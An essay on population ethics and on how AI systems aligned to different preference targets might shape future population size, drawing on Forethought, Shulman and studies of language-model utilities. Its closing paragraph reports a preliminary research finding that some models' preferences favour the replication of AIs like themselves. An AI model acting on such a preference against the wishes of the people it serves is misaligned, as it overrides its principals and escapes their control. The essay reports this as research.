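Philosophers disagree about whether extra happy people make the world better, and each of the main positions has uncomfortable implications.

The total view favours a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller population of very happy people. For example, two trillion people at +1 have twice the total wellbeing of ten billion at +100. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers reject the total view because of it. Spears and 28 other scholars argued in 2021 that this implication alone isn't enough to reject a theory, partly because it is hard to avoid.

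On the neutral view, adding happy people is in itself neither good nor bad. The Economist quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". This fits how most people think about a couple who decide not to have children, but it fits less well with how they think about every couple deciding the same and humanity dying out.

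The neutral view also has a logical problem, which MacAskill illustrates with a woman who has a temporary vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have migraines, but if she waits, she will have a different child without them. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then the two choices must be equally good, yet waiting seems better.

In *Utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2026) defends a version of the neutral view. He thinks parents should ask whether their family would be happier with another child, and if they have the child, should count its happiness equally. If they don't, they need not give weight to a child who will never exist. Chris Bertram replies that there is no clear distinction between the children who will be born and merely possible ones, because policies and personal choices change who is born.

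On a bounded view, more happy people make the world better, but the total value can never pass a ceiling. That sounds closer to what most survey participants think. But Forethought points out that the view's implications depend on whether the ceiling applies to the whole universe or only to humanity's contribution. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe already contains a vast number of other civilisations, humans could add only a small amount by comparison. Within that small range, value would rise almost in proportion to the number of happy people added, so the view would favour filling the reachable stars almost as strongly as the total view does. Only a fairly low ceiling on humanity's own contribution would make a modest population nearly as good as a vast one.

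In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill proposes a new kind of bounded view that he developed with Christian Tarsney. He thinks a future with many different excellent lives would be better than one in which everyone lives the same excellent life, copied as many times as possible. The total view implies the opposite if the copied life is even slightly better than the others. On the Saturation View, near-duplicate lives or experiences add less and less value, and the value of each kind approaches a limit.

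A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that *n* equally happy lives of one kind are worth

1,000*n* / (1,000 + *n*),

and that lives of different kinds don't affect each other's value. The first life is worth almost 1 and the second nearly as much, but a million lives of one kind are worth only 999 in total. A million lives divided equally among a thousand kinds are worth 500,000. Adding more kinds of life then does far more good than adding more copies.

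In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill stresses that the second copy of a life adds almost as much value as the first. He also thinks that a future containing only lives descended from or inspired by humans might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave out many other kinds of mind. Although the Saturation View limits how much value each kind of life can add, it would still favour an enormous population, and probably a much stranger one than most people would choose.

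Elliott Thornley objects that replacing identical excellent lives with varied ones makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that, given a very long life, most people would probably choose many wonderful experiences over repeating the best one forever, even though some moments would then be less good. This comparison will persuade only people who think that what is good across many lives resembles what is good within one.

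### What falling fertility means on each standard

Forethought uses American history to show how much value a total utilitarian might think has been lost because people have small families. It estimates that the United States would now have over a billion people, instead of about 340 million, if its total fertility rate had never dropped below four, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The additional people would have enjoyed life in a rich democracy, and some would have made discoveries that helped the rest of the world.

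On the total view, a billion Americans would be better than 340 million even if they were much less happy. If we measure wellbeing from the point where life is just worth living, the average could fall to about a third of its present level before the larger population became worse. But the estimate assumes that the United States would still have become a rich democracy. Larger families might have slowed the rise in income per person, and many women would have had to give up careers and years of their lives to raise children they did not want. Forethought accepts that even utilitarians could dispute the example. Early utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill supported smaller families because they thought population growth would keep most people poor.

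A total utilitarian can still argue that people's choices leave out most of what matters, because parents usually give little weight to the value of the additional lives when they decide how many children to have. If the only obstacle to a larger population were that each couple left the burden of raising more children to others, people should favor the larger population when asked to choose between two. In the surveys they mostly don't, at least when the choice is between one billion people and ten billion. So on the total view, people seem to undervalue large populations as well as fail to act together to create them.

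Low fertility today would be only a small part of the resulting loss, since even 660 million missing Americans are very few compared with the 10³⁵ human lives that the reachable stars might support. On the total view, it matters far more whether people would ever choose to create those lives, and the survey answers are better evidence of that than birth rates are.

Someone who takes human preferences as the standard can instead argue that a theory is too demanding if it requires people to make large sacrifices for vast numbers of additional lives they don't want. The surveys support this argument more than birth rates do, which give it little support. The surveys also support Forethought's remark that a larger society does not strike people as better, but only when the choice is between populations of billions. They don't support the neutral view, since participants thought that adding a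 happy person improved the world.

Survey answers are weaker evidence about what is good than about what people want. People often ignore scale even when it clearly matters. In one well-known study, participants offered about the same amount to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. A similar failure to take in large numbers could explain why a billion people seemed to respondents hardly better than 100,000. If so, their answers don't count against the total view, just as the bird study doesn't show that the additional 198,000 birds don't matter.

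A standard based on human preferences also has to specify whose preferences count. If only people alive now count, they may choose a small population and, by that standard, wrong nobody. But the members of a larger population would have preferences too, and if they were happy, nearly all of them would presumably be glad to exist. We can't settle the size of the population by consulting everyone who will live, because who will live depends on the decision.

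## What an AI aligned with these preferences would do

Anyone who builds an AI to serve human wishes has to decide whose wishes it serves, and in what form. The AI could carry out each person's instructions, act on everyone's present preferences combined, act on the preferences people would have after long reflection, or serve a few people who own it. These targets could produce very different populations even if everyone had the same desire for children.

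The outcome also depends on whether people have small families today because they prefer them or because children are expensive to raise, since an AI that does nearly all the world's work could make raising children much cheaper.

### How AI changes the price of a child

Robots could do most of the work of raising a child. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman argues that parents would come to prefer them to human nannies. A robot could look after one child day and night, draw on experience with millions of others, and cost almost nothing. Some parents might still want a human nanny, but few people would take the job in a world where everyone is rich. If incomes were roughly equal, a parent would have to work about an hour to pay for an hour of someone else's care.

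Robot nannies help less when parents want to raise their children themselves, because the parents' own time still limits how many children they can raise, as in the time-cost model. Shulman suggests that parents could choose how closely a child bonds with the robot, so that it need not replace them. But a parent with fifty children would still have little time for each one.

Longer fertile lives would relax this limit, because parents could spread their children out over centuries. If every couple had two children at 20, two more at 40, and so on, and nobody died, the population would double every twenty years, and eight billion people would become about 260 trillion in 300 years. A person who never wants more than two children at a time may therefore have far more descendants than a person who wants two in a lifetime.

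Shulman puts the maximum growth rate from ordinary reproduction at about 4 per cent a year, because pregnancy and childhood take time. Digital people, whose minds would run on computers, could multiply faster by copying. If one digital person's copies doubled in number every month, they would outnumber today's humans in under three years.

Digital people might also be very cheap. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a digital mind needed no more, and that much power cost a fifth of a cent an hour, eighty years of life would take about $1,400 of electricity, plus the cost of the computer. The billionaire with a logarithmic taste in the earlier example, who had 100 children at $2 million each, would have about 143,000 at $1,400 each, while a billionaire who wants at most two would still have two. But nobody knows how to run a human mind on a computer, and a copy might not satisfy someone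 who wants a child to raise.

Cheaper childcare does not guarantee more births. Sumner can imagine fertility either falling further or rising a lot, and he describes advanced AI as an "event horizon" beyond which almost no social trend can be forecast. The two forces he has in mind could operate at once. Robots might take over the tiring parts of parenthood, while better entertainment might mean that parents miss out on more during each hour they still spend with a child. Shulman's argument is mainly about what machines could do, so it doesn't settle how many children people would choose to have.

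### Following each person's instructions

Suppose an AI uses each person's resources as that person asks, and that everyone becomes a hundred times richer while the cost of a child stays the same. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that wealth on this scale could reach ordinary people if governments kept redistributing the same share of output as they do now.

There are about four billion women and girls in the world. If they want at most two children each, they have eight billion children, and the next generation is about as large as today's population. If the value they place on children grows logarithmically with the number, and only the price of children has kept families small, they have 200 each, or 800 billion in all.

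Growth would then stop, because if this much larger generation shared the same total resources equally, each woman would again have 100 units and two children. With a logarithmic taste, the population therefore grows until people are no richer than at the start. Few people would choose that outcome for the world, but an AI that handled each request separately would bring it about unless people agreed on a limit or parents had fewer children for their grandchildren's sake.

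### Combining everyone's present preferences

The population size that people collectively favour depends on how their preferences are combined. A majority vote would probably produce a modest population. In the surveys described earlier, people leaned slightly towards a civilisation of one billion happy people over one of ten billion.

If families have stayed small only because children are expensive to raise, the same voters might want both many children of their own and a world that isn't very populous. These wishes conflict, and a vote on population size wouldn't capture how many children each voter wants. An AI that combined people's preferences would have to weigh the two wishes against each other, and current surveys don't show how much of one people would give up for more of the other.

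Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a small version of this approach. They had a language model play American citizens with different backgrounds, six for each question, and recorded how many preferred each of two outcomes. They then trained a smaller model to match those votes. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. So developers can train a model towards combined preferences, at least on simple choices. But the citizens were simulated, and a vote count leaves out how strongly each person feels.

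Bargaining could produce a far larger population than voting. Forethought imagines a society where most people would be content with a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, which would give both groups almost everything they wanted. In the attitude survey, about 8 per cent of respondents strongly preferred the larger civilisation. If people with that preference controlled 8 per cent of the reachable stars and filled them, they would create nearly 10³⁴ lives, based on an estimate by Bostrom and colleagues.

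That bargain works only if the majority doesn't mind what happens in distant galaxies. Forethought warns that a majority could also ban things it doesn't value but a minority values highly. Some survey respondents disliked large populations even when told there was plenty of room, and they might vote for such a ban.

### Preferences after reflection

An AI might instead try to work out what people would want if they were well informed and had thought for a very long time. If people have small families only because children take so much money and time, an accurate picture of life with cheap childcare and plenty of time might lead them to want larger ones, without any change in their tastes. But they might also notice that if everyone had 200 children, each child would end up no richer than people are now.

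Even if people want only a limited number of children, reflection could still lead them to want a large population for moral reasons. In the survey experiments, participants who thought carefully gave answers slightly closer to the total view. Forethought thinks that reflection with help from superintelligent AI might make people much more likely to adopt views on which value grows in proportion to resources.

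It doubts, however, that everyone would reach the same view. People who broadly agree today might disagree a great deal after much longer reflection, just as two walkers who start at the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who both wanted as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind can have them. One might want to fill the stars with humans, and the other with minds that no human would recognise.

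People may also refuse to act on what they would conclude after reflection. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose AI advisers the same way. Someone who learned that her wiser self would give up most of her wealth to create strangers might ignore this. The size of the population is therefore less certain under this target than under the others, and could range from a few billion to as many people as the reachable stars can support.

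### Serving a few owners

Suppose 1,000 people own everything that the four billion women had in the example above, and have the same tastes as those women. The table shows how many children they would have in total if machines could do all the childcare.

| Taste for children | Resources shared among four billion women | Resources held by 1,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at two | 8 billion | 2,000 |
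| Bounded (−1/*n*) | about 88 billion | about 45 million |
| Logarithmic | 800 billion | 800 billion |
| Linear | about 4 trillion | about 4 trillion |

Who owns the resources has almost no effect on the total population if the taste for descendants is logarithmic or linear, but it has a large effect if the taste is capped. In the capped case, the owners want only 2,000 children between them, so the size of the population depends mostly on whether they support everyone else.

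In the interview with Shulman, Wiblin suggests that a society this rich might be able to let everyone live in luxury by sharing only about 1 per cent of world output. But Shulman adds that dictators who no longer need people as soldiers, workers or taxpayers would have fewer practical reasons to treat them well. The population could then be small because a few owners were indifferent, even if most people wanted large families.

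### Why a single unsatiated want could be enough

The main objection to the argument from falling fertility is that people want many things besides children, and if even one of those wants is linear, a very rich person would eventually devote nearly all further spending to it.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with a person whose utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

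Here *x* is her spending on basic goods such as food and housing, and *y* is her spending on simulations of herself. The last term, *g*, is everyone's total spending on something that all people value a little, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, so each has $10,000.

The first dollars spent on basics add a lot, but each further dollar adds less. When a person has spent *x* dollars on basics, one more dollar adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches $400. Beyond that point, a dollar adds more if spent on simulations, where it always adds 0.025. A dollar spent on *g* adds only a five-billionth of that. Each person therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations.

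Suppose everyone agrees to contribute equally to *g*. For each dollar a person gives, the total rises by $10 billion, which adds 0.05 to her utility. That is twice as much as she gets from a dollar of simulations, so she stops buying them. She also spends only $100 on basics, because beyond that another dollar would add less than 0.05. The remaining $9,900 goes to *g*, for a total of $99 trillion. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

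If a digital life costs $100, the uncoordinated people create 960 billion copies of themselves, while the coordinated people create 990 billion other people. Coordination changes who comes to exist but hardly changes how many. The taste for children isn't in the formula, so capping it at two children wouldn't change either number.

A much weaker linear want would have the same effect at higher levels of wealth. If simulations were worth 0.00025 per dollar, a hundredth as much as before, a person would buy only basics until she had spent $4 million on them. Someone with less money than that would appear to have no interest in simulations. Observing how people spend ordinary amounts of money therefore can't rule out linear wants that would dominate their spending if they became rich enough.

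The choice of target matters more if people have no interest in copies of themselves. Without *y* in the formula, uncoordinated people spend all their money on basics. A single owner of all $100 trillion would do the same, because *g* only becomes worth buying at about 10²² dollars. With coordination, people still spend only $100 on basics and put the rest into *g*. An AI that followed each person's instructions would then create no extra people, while one that acted on everyone's combined preferences might create almost a trillion.

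Forethought doubts that contracts between individuals can stop people from leaving others to pay for *g*, and thinks taxes are the most promising method. It also suggests that a single owner might pay for *g* without any contract if she believed the universe contained many similar decision-makers. She could treat her choice as evidence that they would make the same one.

Unlimited wants need not involve more people. Forethought mentions people who might want to own ever more galaxies or have ever more shrines to themselves. People might also agree to leave much of space as a nature reserve. So people who want a limited number of children could still have an endless demand for resources. That demand would lead to a vast population only if the things they want without limit contain minds or need minds to produce them.

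### How people spend large fortunes today

Rich people mostly don't give away a large share of what they have. We would expect them to if they had strong altruistic wants that are slow to satiate. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, they earn $800 billion a year from it and give about $50 billion to charity, roughly 6 per cent of that income. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give a smaller proportion of their wealth than less wealthy people do.

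The low share is evidence against strong altruistic wants, but many billionaires may have other wants that are hard to satisfy. A founder may care about controlling a company or ranking high on the rich list, and giving money away makes both harder. Some also plan to give more later or in their wills. If their altruistic wants are linear but very weak, even a billion dollars may be too little for those wants to outweigh the others.

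People may also divide their money by rules that depend little on price. Forethought observes that when people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar, they rarely move money from their personal spending to those charities. They behave as though they had set aside a fixed share for good causes. Such people would not spend more on *g* even if an agreement made it ten billion times cheaper.

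Spending a fixed share on new lives would keep the unsatiated want from taking over the whole budget, but the number of new lives would still grow with wealth. If people spent 6 per cent of the $100 trillion on new lives at $100 each, they would create 60 billion. If they became a thousand times richer, they would create 60 trillion. The logarithmic taste implies spending a fixed share, so that taste is scale-seeking too. The population would stay small only if people spent a shrinking share on new lives as they grew richer.

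### Who would end up with the resources

After AI takes over most work, ownership may shift towards people with unusual preferences. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Patel consider a world in which machines can do every job and nearly all income comes from capital. They expect that, unless governments redistribute heavily, people who start out very rich, save most of their income and take suitable risks will end up owning almost everything. High birth rates would not help a group gain wealth, because each child would inherit less.

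Trammell and Patel consider risks suitable if they roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The rule calls for much more caution than a linear want would. Suppose a coin toss returns three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. The average return is 50 per cent, so an owner who values each dollar equally stakes everything every time. After ten tosses she has a one in 1,024 chance of having 59,049 times her starting wealth, and otherwise she has nothing. An owner who follows the Kelly rule stakes a quarter of her wealth each time, and after five heads and five tails she is about 80 per cent richer.

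Forethought nevertheless expects owners with linear wants to gain resources from those whose wants satiate. Someone with limited wants might happily trade a claim to distant galaxies, which aliens may already have settled, for a smaller but certain amount near Earth. An owner with linear wants would accept that risk and take the other side of the deal. The two predictions differ partly because they describe different situations. If 1,024 bold owners each make ten separate bets, about one of them should win an enormous fortune, and the group may end up with more than the cautious investors. If they keep staking everything for long enough, they will all go broke.

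As noted earlier, patience can serve almost any goal, so neither prediction shows that these owners would want more people.

Trammell and Patel think that if governments limited inequality by capping the ratio of the highest income to the typical one, the most fertile groups could come to dominate the future after all. Parents would no longer have to choose between having more children and having better-off ones, because education would not affect pay and redistribution would make up for smaller inheritances. Policies meant to give everyone an equal say could therefore give more influence to the people who want the most children.

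### AI workers

An AI could also create a great many minds as workers, the possibility Barnett raises. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that capturing 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person. On hardware as efficient as the brain, that power could run 50,000 AIs per person, each with the computing power of a human brain, or 400 trillion AIs for eight billion people. Even if only one in a thousand were conscious, conscious AIs would outnumber humans fifty to one.

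People whose wants were all satisfied would not need trillions of AI workers to serve them, but rivalry could lead them to create the workers anyway. In Shulman's scenario, a country that held back while others built up their machine economies could soon be outmatched. Its citizens might want two children each and a comfortable life, and still vote to create the workers for protection.

These workers would count towards the population only if they had experiences that mattered morally. Even then, people might give little thought to the quality of their lives. Forethought points out that self-interested people might create digital servants whose lives have little value or are even bad.

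### How language models value numbers of lives

Researchers have begun to measure how today's AI models respond to numbers of lives. Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then calculated the utilities that best explained the answers. For different numbers of lives, or amounts of wellbeing, they fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* · ln *N* + *b*,

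which often matched the utilities closely. This is the logarithmic shape from the first section, so saving 2,000 lives instead of 1,000 adds as much utility as saving two instead of one. A model that applied it to gambles would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving either one person or a million.

The curve may reflect how easily the model tells two numbers apart more than how much it values them. The method infers utilities from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another. If a model chooses 2,000 lives over 1,000 as reliably as it chooses two over one, the method assigns the two differences the same size, regardless of how the model would choose between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking models about gambles. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its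 possible outcomes.

They also excluded people and groups for which the logarithmic curve fitted poorly, so the published curves look more regular than the full set of answers. The questions were about saving lives or improving wellbeing, not creating people who would not otherwise exist. A curve fitted to the quantities they tested may not hold for 10³⁵ lives.

Later studies also find that models respond weakly to size. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. Among the nine models that were trained further after their initial training on text, ratings grew in proportion to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, so doubling the money raised a rating by about 1 to 29 per cent. The usual exponent for humans, 0.88, implies a rise of 84 per cent, but it comes from people's choices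 rather than ratings of their feelings. Models' responses to small sums of money may also be a poor guide to how they treat lives.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5 9B has a utility of 2.91 for saving 60 humans, 2.27 for saving two humans, and −2.16 for saving one cockroach. Going from two humans to 60 therefore raises utility much less (by 0.64) than going from one cockroach to two humans (by 4.43). The study also reports a gap between models' measured utilities and their behaviour, so reading these numbers as goals the models pursue would be a mistake.

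The measurements also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices either in isolation or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. If an AI used such trade-offs to plan a future population, describing its task differently could noticeably change the plan.

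Some models' choices also favour the spread of AIs like themselves. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much they would help an AI to replicate and how similar the copies would be to it. These scores correlated moderately with the models' utilities, with correlations above 50 per cent for some models. The researchers call this result preliminary, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. But if a powerful AI had such a preference and acted on it, it could create vast numbers of minds even if the people it was meant to serve wanted only two children each.
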